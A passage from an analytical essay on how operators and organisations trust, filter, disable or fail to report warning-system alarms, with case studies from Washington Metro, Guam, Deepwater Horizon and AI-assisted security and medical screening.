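The same reasoning changes how Bono's trial looks. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. In the AI group's queue, the agent had cleared 20 emails, one of them malicious. The error rates in the trial imply these average scores for those 20, leaving out the part of their pay that depended on speed:

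| Policy for the 20 cleared emails | Average points |
|---|---|
| Analysts judge them without AI | 15.7 |
| Analysts judge them after seeing the AI's verdict | 18.5 |
| Accept every "not malicious" verdict | 19.0 |

The analysts who missed nearly three times as many attacks still scored higher, because they raised far fewer false alarms on the other 19 emails. Under the trial's scoring, they should have trusted the reassuring verdicts slightly more.

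The ranking depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is less than about 5 times as bad, accepting every verdict is the best of these policies. Between 5 and 14 times, the analysts with AI do best, and above 14 times, the analysts without AI do best. A company that considers a missed attack 100 times as bad as a false alarm could therefore fairly say that its analysts trust the agent too much, but a company that uses Bono's 4-to-1 ratio could not.

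Human review can reduce false alarms but cause more real threats to be missed. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security centre whose reviewers recognise 90 per cent of real attacks. When they review every alarm instead of 12 per cent of them, the false-alarm rate drops from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent, but detection also drops from 97.1 to 88.5 per cent. When 1 event in 100 is an attack, full review is better only if a miss is less than about 140 times as bad as a false alarm. These figures depend on the model's assumed error rates, but the same problem can arise wherever reviewers are able to overrule alarms, because they may dismiss real ones by mistake.

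### What would show that trust is excessive

To show that operators trust a warning system too much, a study has to compare aided and unaided people in the cases where the system was right as well as those where it was wrong. People who rely sensibly on a good system can still make a wrong decision after a wrong alarm, and they will also do worse than an unaided group when the system fails.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compares the gains and losses from accepting AI recommendations when reviewing court rulings against defendants who didn't respond to a lawsuit. It counts a loss, or over-reliance, when reviewers accept a wrong recommendation on a question that unaided reviewers got right, and a gain when they accept a correct recommendation on a question that unaided reviewers got wrong. The gains exceeded the losses. The same comparison for a warning system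 would also have to weight the two by how much harm a miss and a false alarm each cause.

A net loss on that measure would show that people were better off without the aid, but not why. To show that a person trusted it too much, we need evidence of what he knew at the time. If he had seen information strong enough to outweigh the aid's track record and still followed the aid, he made a mistake given what he knew. The students in Skitka's study came close to this when they followed advice that contradicted gauges they knew to be infallible. Those who read the gauges clearly made an error, but whether those who never looked also did depends on whether looking was worth the interruption.

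Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and complacency* that an operator is complacent only if he looks less often than the best possible monitoring schedule requires. Someone who watches several processes can't look at all of them all the time, and will miss some failures even when following that schedule. Few experiments calculate the schedule, so many reports of complacency show that people missed a failure without showing that they looked too rarely.

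Researchers can also change the aid's reliability or the penalty for errors and see whether people adjust. If people trust a system just as much after it becomes less reliable, or after the penalty for a miss rises tenfold, their trust is hard to defend as a calculated policy. The behavior of Vicente and Matute's participants is hard to defend in the same way, because they repeated the AI's errors in decisions that they made alone.

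By these standards, there is good evidence of excessive trust in some of the laboratory errors of commission and in the errors that continue after the aid is removed. The mammography and phishing studies establish only that when a detector misses a threat, the people behind it are much less likely to catch it than they would be alone. An institution therefore can't work out how many threats will get past both by multiplying the detector's miss rate by that of unaided staff. If a detector misses 20 per cent of attacks and unaided analysts miss 17 per cent, multiplication gives 3.4 per cent. If analysts instead miss 46 per cent of the attacks the detector misses, as in Bono's trial, the result is 9.2 per cent.

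### How a low threshold affects trust in silence

Security staff seem aware of the danger. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), practitioners ranked over-reliance on language models above the models' tendency to make things up, and worried that a trusted model might wrongly clear an attack. One of them proposed tuning the models to "tend more towards false positives". This would reduce the number of attacks the models miss, but it would also give staff more reason to trust them when they report no threat.

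The detector with a d′ of 3 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, whose thresholds the cost rule set earlier, shows the size of the effect:

| | Miss 100 times as bad | Miss 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that are real | About 1 in 16 | About 1 in 236 |
| Silences that hide a threat | About 1 in 4,300 | About 1 in 64,000 |

Lowering the threshold makes an alarm about 15 times less likely to be real, and it makes a threat about 15 times less likely to be present when the system is silent. An operator is therefore right to trust alarms less and silence more.

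Operators trust silence too much when they forget that the chance of a threat is 1 in 64,000 only while the detector works and the threat is one it can detect. If a camera feed fails, silence carries no information, and the chance returns to the base rate of 1 in 1,000, which is 64 times as high, but the operator notices no difference. The software also gave no alert at Antioch High School, where the gun was out of view. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers may overlook a change in an AI system's performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

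Experience is unlikely to correct the operator's trust. An operator who passes 100 cases without an alarm each day would encounter a missed threat about once in 640 working days, and might not learn of it even then. False alarms come every day, and they take up time the operator could have spent looking at cases without an alarm.

Irritation with false alarms can keep people from trusting a system too much. The students in the joystick experiment who kept glancing at the gauge would have been protected if their aid had broken. But they had only one gauge to watch, and an operator with hundreds of cameras can't keep up the same habit.

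If a person who distrusts an alarm silences it, other people have less reason to assume they are safe when they hear nothing. After someone silenced the radar-warning alarm on the American warship off Bahrain, the crew could no longer take the lack of a beep to mean that no hostile radar was tracking the ship.

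## Why do operators and organisations hold back anomalies?

An institution that fears missing a threat wants its staff to report every doubtful sign, including signs that the warning system itself has failed. But reporting takes staff time and may bring them awkward questions or blame, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If the institution and its staff each weigh their own losses from a missed threat against their own losses from a false alarm, they will set different thresholds for reporting the same sign.

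### The operator's private cost ratio

Suppose an institution considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. It should want a report whenever the probability of a threat exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. An operator there loses 1 unit, in blame and wasted time, for reporting a threat that doesn't exist. The operator loses 100 units for staying silent about a real one, but only if managers find out, which happens 5 per cent of the time, so the average loss from silence is 5 units.

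With $c$ for the cost of a false report, $L$ for the penalty for silence and $d$ for the chance of discovery, the operator gains by reporting when

$$p\,d\,L > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{c + dL} = \frac{1}{1 + 5} \approx 17\%$$

For the operator, a miss is only 5 times as bad as a false alarm. The operator is therefore better off not reporting a sign with a 10 per cent chance of being a real threat, even though that chance is 100 times the institution's threshold.

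These numbers are invented, but they show why harsher punishment is a weak remedy. Raising the penalty for silence tenfold lowers the operator's threshold to about 2 per cent, while making discovery certain instead lowers it to 1 per cent. A heavier penalty also gives people who have already kept quiet more reason to hide it. If the tenfold penalty makes discovery ten times less likely, the threshold returns to 17 per cent. Reducing the operator's loss from a false report from 1 unit to 0.005 would match the operator's threshold to the institution's, which is the idea behind protected reporting.

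The same formula predicts over-reporting when people have much to lose by staying silent and little to lose by reporting, as with the banks that file defensively. It also leaves out the many people who report a danger because they think they should, whatever the consequences for themselves. The formula is therefore better at predicting whether a change in blame will make people report more or less than at predicting how many will report.

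### Why a faulty detector is harder to report

A correct report that a detector is faulty may be less welcome than a report of a real threat, because work may have to stop and the managers who bought or approved the system have to explain themselves. The reporter may also have to admit working around the fault for months. Petrov believed he was not rewarded because his correct judgement had embarrassed the satellite system's designers.

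Let $r$ be what a correct or incorrect report costs the reporter in these ways. The condition becomes

$$p > \frac{c + r}{c + dL}$$

If $r$ is 3 units, the operator's threshold for reporting rises from 17 to 67 per cent. If $r$ is 5 or more, the operator gains nothing by reporting, even when the threat is certain.

A fault also does no visible harm until a threat arrives. The camera at Y-12, for example, had been out of order for about six months before the break-in. Suppose a threat arrives during one unreported fault in ten. The operator's expected penalty for silence falls from 5 units to 0.5, so the operator's threshold for reporting is 67 per cent even if $r$ is zero. The institution's expected loss also falls by a factor of ten, but it is still 100 times the cost of a false report, so the institution should want reports of any fault that is more than 1 per cent likely.

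### Dismissal: the track circuits at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents.

Metro kept its trains apart with about 3,000 track circuits. Each sends an electrical signal through a section of rail to a receiver, and a train's wheels divert the signal. When the receiver loses it, the system treats the section as occupied and holds back the trains behind. Five days before the crash, a crew replaced a part on one circuit near Fort Totten and had to turn up its transmitter's power. A stray signal then reached the receiver by another route, so the system treated the section as empty even with a train on it.

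The circuit failed to detect almost every train for the next five days. Most continued into the next section, which detected them normally. But on 22 June one train entered slowly and stopped entirely within the faulty section. The system then signalled the train behind it to accelerate to 55 miles an hour.

Software in the control centre was designed to detect such failures. According to the NTSB, it raised about 3,000 alarms a week for circuits that seemed to lose a train and another 5,000 for circuits that showed a train where there was none, or about one alarm every 76 seconds on average. Many came from circuits that flickered between the two states, so Metro had classed both kinds as minor. If no controller acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it.

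An NTSB investigator said that the alarms were "being ignored" because there were so many (Tyson, Washington Post, 2010). But the board concluded in its report that nobody could have expected the controllers to know a collision was coming, since the alarms cleared themselves and Metro had not made clear how to respond to them. The important decision came earlier, when somebody chose a setting that treated every such alarm as unimportant.

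That setting put two different faults in the same class. A circuit that wrongly shows a train delays the service, whereas a circuit that loses a real train removes the protection against a collision. Engineers could also have narrowed the problem down, because about 100 circuits produced most of the alarms. They already had a program that searched past records for circuits that had lost trains, and after the crash they began running it twice a day.

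### Switching off: the altitude warning at Guam

Korean Air Flight 801 crashed on approach to Guam on 6 August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board, according to *Boeing 747-300*, a page by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's radar there had a function that warns controllers when an aircraft is too low, but it gave no warning because FAA staff had almost completely disabled it to stop nuisance alerts.

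Staff had inhibited the warning by shrinking the area it covered to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, less than 4 per cent of the full circle. NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) dates the steps. Staff prepared the change in March 1993 and put it into operation in February 1995. They reportedly agreed to keep it only until someone found a better solution, but no document records the agreement. Evaluators noted in July 1995 that the warning was inhibited and stated that a notice had gone out to pilots, though nobody could later find one. New software carried the same setting over in April 1996.

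Two years before the crash, the evaluators recorded that the warning was off. That record may have made the anomaly look as if others had already dealt with it.

The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, with adjusted settings that still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, leaving it on from February 1995 would have given controllers about 16,000 nuisance alarms by the day of the crash. Saving 228 people would have been well worth that many alarms, but the staff could not know that a crash was coming, and controllers who had dealt with thousands of false warnings might have been slow to act on the real one.

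The NTSB thought a working warning system would probably have made a difference. According to its findings, reprinted in the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), the system would have alerted controllers about 64 seconds before impact, early enough for them to warn the crew and for the crew to climb. But the NTSB named the crew's handling of the approach as the probable cause and the disabled warning as a contributing factor. The captain did not react properly to the first officer's call to abandon the landing, so he might have responded the same way to a warning from the ground.

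### Switching off: the gas alarms on the Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico that exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. Its chief electronics technician, Michael Williams, testified that the crew routinely set some gas detectors to an "inhibited" mode. A detector in this mode reported gas to the control panel but sounded no alarm. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the purpose was to stop false alarms from waking the crew at night.

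Williams said he had discovered the practice about a year earlier and complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010). His supervisors told him they had orders to leave the alarm as it was. Transocean, which owned the rig, disputed his account. It released statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and a report of an inspection that April, which found no inhibited detectors except those being serviced, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*.

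Both accounts could be true. An inspector may have visited on a day when every detector was set correctly, and crew members could have heard alarms from detectors that nobody had inhibited. The Coast Guard accepted that several detectors were bypassed or out of order, but its evidence that detectors were routinely inhibited comes from Williams.

Dillon and colleagues give the rig as an example of a disabled alarm, but the inhibited detectors were only part of a wider failure to act on warnings of gas. The bridge received several gas alarms on the night, but the crew there did not shut down the engines because Transocean had not trained them to recognise when a shutdown was necessary. Shutting down the engines might have prevented or delayed one of the explosions. The rig's procedures also required the crew to sound the general alarm by hand after two detectors had gone off, and they did not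 do so.

The Coast Guard found a second bypass that had lasted longer, on a system that cut the rig's electricity when ventilation failed so that gas could not reach a live circuit. Someone told the chief electrician that crews had bypassed the system for the past five years, and that Transocean's other rigs did the same. An audit seven months before the explosion had also found a panel in the drillers' cabin showing so many faults that its fire and gas detection did not work, and the two drillers on duty had not noticed.

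### Non-reporting: the near-collisions at Rosslyn

Four years before Fort Totten, Metro nearly had the same accident. In June 2005, a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two trains, and the drivers behind them had to use their emergency brakes in the tunnel. The near-collisions went unreported. An engineer investigating a different problem at the station overheard someone mention them and started asking questions, according to the NTSB.

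His inquiry led Metro to issue a bulletin on testing circuits. Technicians test a circuit by laying a metal connector across the rails to imitate a train. At Rosslyn the faulty circuit passed with the connector at either end but failed with it in the middle, so the bulletin required the middle test. When the NTSB interviewed five technicians and a supervisor after Fort Totten, none of them had heard of the bulletin, although all had worked for Metro when it was issued. The NTSB concluded that the middle test would have exposed the Fort Totten fault and prevented the accident.

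Two crews worked on that circuit in its last five days. The first crew installed the new part, saw the circuit flickering and told the maintenance centre, which opened a work order but took no other immediate action. The next day, a second crew noticed the flickering during routine maintenance. They wrote it in a logbook at the station but did not tell the maintenance centre, because the weather was getting worse and the circuit had passed their test. They assumed the first crew would come back.

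A call to the maintenance centre would have taken the second crew a few minutes, but they thought the danger was low and that somebody else was dealing with the problem. Their explanation does not mention fear of punishment. The NTSB did find that Metro tended to blame front-line staff for accidents, and a technician complained that meetings had turned into "rule, rule, rule". But that finding is about the organisation in general, and the NTSB does not say why the drivers at Rosslyn said nothing.

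How much an operator personally risks by raising a false alarm, relative to missing a threat, therefore explains less than it first seems to. Williams complained, the installers reported the flickering and the evaluators at Guam recorded the disabled warning. In each case the information went no further than people who had the authority to act on it, much as the concern about the Tumbler Ridge account stayed inside OpenAI.

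### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how this can happen without fear or dishonesty. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the loss of a space shuttle in 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The rubber seals in the joint were not supposed to be damaged at all. Engineers first found erosion on one of them after the shuttle programme's second flight, in 1981. They analysed it, decided that enough margin remained and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared, they analysed and accepted that too.

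Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Once a group accepts a departure from the design, it judges the next departure against that one. In her account, most of the people involved followed the rules and wrote everything down, so outsiders who checked the paperwork would have found little wrong. She rejected the view that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

Her evidence is a detailed history of one programme, which she wrote knowing how it ended. Organisations also accept many departures that turn out to be harmless, and these rarely get such a detailed history. Still, parts of the Metro and Deepwater Horizon cases fit her description closely. A crew that believes the whole fleet runs with a safety system in bypass no longer regards the bypass as an anomaly. Almost every Metro driver who crossed the faulty section briefly lost the signal that sets the train's speed,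 but drivers lost it so often for ordinary reasons that none reported it.

If normalisation is the cause, promising not to punish people will not help much, because they aren't hiding anything. They underestimate the danger, and their estimate falls below even a low threshold for reporting.

### Near misses that look like successes

Each safe outcome is usually only weak evidence that a fault is harmless. Suppose engineers think a fault is equally likely to be harmless or to destroy 1 flight in 100. After 24 safe flights with the fault, the probability that it is dangerous falls only from 50 to 44 per cent, because even with a dangerous fault, all 24 flights would be safe 79 per cent of the time. If the dangerous version destroyed 1 flight in 10, the probability would fall to 7 per cent. Safe outcomes can therefore rule out a fault that often causes disaster, but they are little use for ruling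 out the rare catastrophes that warning systems are meant to catch.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants rated the manager of a fictional unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and better than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a rover on Mars in risky weather. Those who knew of earlier near misses were more likely to drive than those who did not.

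Near misses can make people bolder or more careful, depending on how the event looks. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people felt safer when they saw the event as a disaster that did not happen, and took more care when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The flickering circuits were the first kind, because trains passed over them all day without incident. The emergency stops at Rosslyn were the second kind, and the engineer investigated once he heard of them.

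These experiments used written scenarios in which participants had nothing to lose. They show that people can mistake luck for competence even when nobody has a reason to deceive, but they do not measure how strongly this affects engineers who would be held responsible for a crash.

### Bonuses for having nothing to report

Some employers pay a bonus to teams that go a certain time without an injury. This raises $r$ in the formula, because even an accurate report costs the reporter and the rest of the team their bonus. Colleagues may also press an injured worker to keep quiet.

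Some evidence suggests that such goals suppress reports. Glenn Pransky and colleagues (1999) questioned workers at three industrial sites. Fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30 per cent had missed work or moved to restricted duties because of one. Workers mentioned fear of reprisals and managers who had ignored earlier reports. Managers' efforts to reach a goal of no reported injuries had created further obstacles to reporting. The study had no comparison sites without such a goal, so it cannot separate the effect of the goal from the other causes.

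Hester Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed apprentice carpenters who worked on sites with different policies. Injury reporting was about 50 per cent less common where employers disciplined workers who got hurt, but they found little sign that incentive schemes by themselves made a difference. On this evidence, punishment suppresses reports more than the loss of a bonus does.

Injury counts can also mislead managers who receive every report. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, executives were visiting partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work. According to the NTSB, Metro's board received figures on escalator and car-park injuries but not the required updates on unresolved safety audits. Those injury figures did not measure whether the track circuits could detect a train.

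### Secrecy and blame in nuclear commands

The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for these problems in the US nuclear forces, which had most reason to avoid them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched their records for accidents and near-accidents, and asked whether the commands had learned from them. He concluded that several things made it hard for them to learn. The causes of an incident were often ambiguous, and commanders had an interest in blaming an operator instead of a system they had designed. Operators who expected blame had reason to leave things out of their reports. Secrecy kept the reports they did make from other units that could have used them.

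One of his cases is from 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, when radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile launched from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Nothing exploded, because the operators had confused a satellite coming into the radar's view with a simulated attack on a test tape that someone was running at the time. In November 1979, test data again appeared on NORAD's live displays. The repetition fits Sagan's claim that the lesson of the first error did not spread. However, the second error came 17 years later and involved different equipment, so it could have happened even in an organisation that learned well.

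Secrecy makes his argument hard to test. He could count only the incidents that left a trace, and commands that learned quietly from a mistake would have left fewer traces than those that repeated it. But he does show that strict discipline and an extreme fear of error did not guarantee honest reporting, even where the error could have started a nuclear war.

### How much goes unreported?

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second record of the same events, such as patients' notes in hospitals. In 2012, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared hospitals' incident reports with the harm that reviewers had found in Medicare patients' notes. Staff had not reported 86 per cent of that harm. A follow-up in 2025, on patients treated in 2018, found that hospitals had failed to capture about half of the harm.

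Tahira Probst and Armando Estrada (2010) surveyed 425 employees in relatively dangerous industries anonymously and found 2.48 unreported accidents for each reported one. Probst and colleagues (2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 construction contractors with insurance records, and related the gap to employees' views of each company's commitment to safety.

| Setting | Share missing from the reports |
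|---|---|
| US hospitals, 2012 report | 86% |
| US hospitals, 2025 report | About 50% |
| Employees in five dangerous industries | 71% |
| Construction firms with a poor safety climate | 81% |
| Construction firms with a good safety climate | 47% |

The two hospital figures come from different samples a decade apart, so the fall is not a reliable measure of progress. The construction figures suggest that management affects reporting, but also that even firms with a good reputation among their own staff left nearly half of the injuries unreported.

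These figures all concern harm that had already happened. An anomaly that hurts nobody usually leaves no second record, so nobody can calculate what share of anomalies goes unreported. The share is probably higher than for injuries, since a broken arm is harder to overlook than a flickering circuit.

The 2012 hospital report also examined why reports were missing. For 62 per cent of all the harmful events, staff had not considered the event reportable. For another 25 per cent, they normally reported such events but had not done so this time. Most reports were therefore missing because staff did not recognise the event as reportable, which is closer to Vaughan's explanation than to the calculating operator. However, hospital administrators supplied these reasons afterwards, and it is safer to say that staff did not think an event counted than that they were afraid to report it.

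### Filtering nuisance alarms

The people who silenced these alarms could argue that they had to. No controller can study 8,000 alarms a week, and a driller who is woken at 3 a.m. by a false alarm every few nights will be tired at work. If an institution never filtered its alarms, its staff would stop listening to them.

The reply is right that alarms need filtering. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a filter is worth having only if it removes more than 1,000 false alarms for each real threat it hides. Good filters use extra evidence, such as whether a circuit lost only one train or the last fifty, which makes the detector better at telling threats from harmless cases. Turning the alarm off uses no evidence and removes every correct alarm along with the false ones.

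One practical way to tell filtering from suppression is to check whether someone estimated how many threats the filter would hide before relying on it. After the Guam crash, the FAA flew aircraft at 23 sites to find out whether the altitude warning would sound, and discovered another inhibited area at Florence, South Carolina. If the staff who shrank the ring at Guam had checked beforehand which approaches would lose their warning, they would have found that all of them would.

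A filter also needs an owner, a written reason and a review date, because the people who remember that it was temporary eventually leave. The people who depend on the alarm must know about the filter too. The FAA also kept the altitude warning at Aspen, Colorado, out of service because the mountains set off so many false alerts, but it said it had told pilots, who could then take more care. Pilots approaching Guam had no reason to think that anything was missing.

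The inhibited detectors on the Deepwater Horizon are the hardest to classify. If Williams was right, the information still reached the control panel, and letting a watchkeeper decide whether to wake everyone is a reasonable way to filter alarms on a ship, provided the watchkeeper knows when to sound the general alarm and does so at once. Transocean's crew held their fire drills at the same time on the same day every week, and never practised for a blowout that would force them to abandon the rig.

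## Which measures reduce the harm, and what does each cost?

### A more sensitive detector

A more sensitive detector can reduce both misses and false alarms, which changing the threshold cannot do. In the worked example, a detector with a d′ of 3 and a threshold set for a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm caught 768 of 1,000 threats and raised about 11,700 false alarms. With a d′ of 4 and a threshold set by the same rule, it would catch 923 threats and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

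Sensitivity improves when the detector gets new evidence, such as readings from a second kind of sensor. Collecting this evidence costs money, and when the system monitors people, it usually reduces privacy too, because most of the extra evidence is about harmless people.

Employers can also look for people who are better at telling threats from harmless items. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, participants who searched well when targets were common raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. The correlation was only −0.32, so a selection test based on it would be a rough guide to how many false alarms an applicant would raise.

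### Graded alarms

A graded alarm indicates how likely the threat is, for example with a yellow light for "possible" and a red one for "probable". In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared three versions of the same detector in a simulated chemical plant. The 44 students who took part had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container, based only on the alarm.

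Each version raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, of which about 29 were correct. The first version used the same alarm for all 68. The second divided them into 16 alarms that were correct 88 per cent of the time and 52 warnings that were correct 29 per cent of the time. The third split those warnings into 18 that were correct half the time and 34 that were correct 18 per cent of the time.

| | One kind of alarm | Two grades | Three grades |
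|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that participants acted on | 38 | 28 | 29 |
| Real faults they ignored (estimate) | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Unnecessary repairs (estimate) | 22 | 11 | 9 |

The estimates assume that participants chose at random among alerts of the same grade, because those alerts were indistinguishable. Both graded systems significantly reduced unnecessary repairs, but the differences in misses could be due to chance. Participants acted on every top-grade alarm but only 1 of the 34 lowest-grade warnings.

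The experiment penalised misses and false alarms equally, so ignoring a warning with an 18 per cent chance of being right was the correct choice. If a miss were 20 times as bad as a false alarm, ignoring those warnings would be a serious mistake. Grading warnings therefore shifts the cry-wolf effect to the lowest grade, which staff may come to treat as no warning at all.

If staff ignore the lowest grade anyway, the designer could leave it out. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) compared a plain high-threshold alarm with a plain low-threshold alarm and with graded alarms. Although the high-threshold alarm itself missed more faults, the people using it missed the fewest, presumably because they acted on it more often. This supports Roulston and Smith's argument that a higher threshold can sometimes prevent more harm. But 30 per cent of the containers in the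 earlier experiment were faulty, and when threats are much rarer, even a high threshold can leave most alarms false.

Graded advice may also help less as detectors improve. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, people searching subway passengers' bags did better with graded advice as the detector's reliability rose from 70 to 80 per cent, but did worse at 90 per cent. With plain "danger" or "safe" advice, they kept improving. Only six people worked at each reliability level, so the drop at 90 per cent needs confirmation.

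Giving people more information about a detector doesn't reliably help either. *The message matters* found that users raised as many false alarms when a cancer-detection aid labelled a cancer "likely" as when it labelled one "present". *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* found that users of a more transparent aid raised more false alarms when the aid was right 33 or 66 per cent of the time, but found no difference when it was right 83 per cent of the time.

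Chowdhury and Tanvir propose showing security analysts a corrected probability with an uncertainty label, and escalating highly uncertain alerts even if they fall below the threshold. But they count an alert as highly uncertain only if its probability is between 45 and 55 per cent, and their threshold is 9.1 per cent, so the extra rule never changes a decision. They tested the design in simulation, without analysts.

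### Removing alarms that need no action

Chemical plants and refineries limit how many alarms one operator should receive. The limits come from two technical standards and from earlier editions of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a guide by an association of equipment users. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects them:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
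|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time with more alarms than the operator can handle | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a day or so | Under 5 | More than 20 |

The first target is based on the assumption that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover. Washington Metro's control centre received about eight track-circuit alarms every ten minutes.

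To meet the targets, a team reviews the alarms, keeps those that require an operator to act and records the reason for each. Plants with little time start with the few alarms that repeat most often. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which silences it for a limited time. The staff who disabled the altitude warning at Guam set no time limit, and the change, which was meant to be temporary, lasted two and a half years.

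Removing alarms can deprive operators of information. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that companies may have to cut alarms to a tenth of their current number and struggle to do so while keeping operators aware of what the plant is doing. Average alarm counts can also make a system look better than it is. The IChemE Safety Centre points out that operators hardly need alarms when a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset.

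Boston Medical Center achieved one of the largest reductions in hospital alarms. Its heart monitors had been giving only low-level warnings before some life-threatening events. *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014) reports that in a six-week trial, staff upgraded those warnings to crisis alarms, which require immediate action, and nurses tailored the settings to each patient. Audible alarms fell from 87,823 to 9,967 a week, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital*. Emergency resuscitation calls halved, and the hospital found no harm from missed events. But a single unit has few resuscitation calls in six weeks, so the halving is weak evidence that patients were safer.

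Other hospitals have had mixed results. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies from intensive care. In one, adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15 per cent reduced alarms that needed no action by up to 43 per cent. In another, total alarms rose after staff tailored the limits. The review also cites a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on alarm frequency, and the nine studies rarely measured patient outcomes. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) found that new default settings and a standard training session did not relieve alarm fatigue in an intensive care unit.

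A hospital can also reduce alarms by accepting more risk to the patient before an alarm sounds. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that lowering the limit for slow-heart-rate alarms from 40 to 35 beats a minute, and waiting ten more seconds before sounding them, would remove up to 97 per cent of them. But anaesthetists in a survey thought about 48 beats a minute was a reasonable limit.

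Since January 2026, the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) have required the US hospitals it accredits to improve the safety of their alarm systems. Alarm counts alone would be a poor test of compliance, because a hospital could lower them by switching alarms off.

### Thresholds that operators can adjust

An operator may know something the designer did not, such as that a particular patient's heart normally beats fast. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, by Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, describes a 1998 experiment by Mark Lehto and colleagues in which people adjusted their own thresholds. They did nearly as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically, but moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30 per cent of the time.

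Botzer and colleagues then tested what information would help. In their experiment, 72 engineering students inspected simulated products with an alarm whose setting they could change after every ten items. The fault rate was 15 or 85 per cent. Students lost 120 points for a miss and 50 for a false alarm, or the reverse. All the students knew these figures, and some also saw how often the alarm would be right or wrong at each setting.

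| Extra information | Average loss per product |
|---|---|
| None | 11.75 points |
| Hit rate and false-alarm rate | 9.87 points |
| Predictive values of alarms and of silence | 8.67 points |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically reliable. Students who saw predictive values moved the threshold nearly as far as they should have when the fault rate changed. When the costs changed, students moved it on average only about a quarter of the correct distance, whatever information they had.

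Operators can therefore help adjust a threshold to local conditions, but they are poor at applying a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A sensible arrangement is for the institution to fix that weighting and for operators to adjust the threshold when the base rate of threats changes. The system would show operators the predictive values and record every change. This will be difficult for rare threats, because there are too few cases to estimate the predictive values accurately.

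### Training that includes failures

People who have only seen a system work may not know how to tell when it fails. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, exposed some of their 24 participants to wrong advice from a diagnostic aid during training. Those participants later checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice. But the researchers warned, based on the experiment, that such training might not be enough to stop people following wrong advice.

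Telling users about a system's failures may also help. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, 40 participants searched for cancers with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who had read about the aid's drawbacks raised fewer false alarms in response to its errors than those who had read about its benefits.

But written information is easy to ignore. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes Tesla's recall of two million cars in December 2023, after an investigation of crashes involving its driver-assistance software. Tesla sent the cars an update with more prominent alerts and a written summary that drivers could skip, but it provided no training.

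Failure training takes staff away from work, and it may also lead them to dismiss correct alarms. Trainers have to show failures more often than they really happen, or trainees would wait months to see one. Staff may then expect failures at that rate on the job.

### Inserted test threats

Airport X-ray machines can add the image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. This is called threat image projection. If the software puts a test into 1 bag in 50, a screener who checks 1,000 bags a shift sees 20 apparent threats, when otherwise they might not see one in years.

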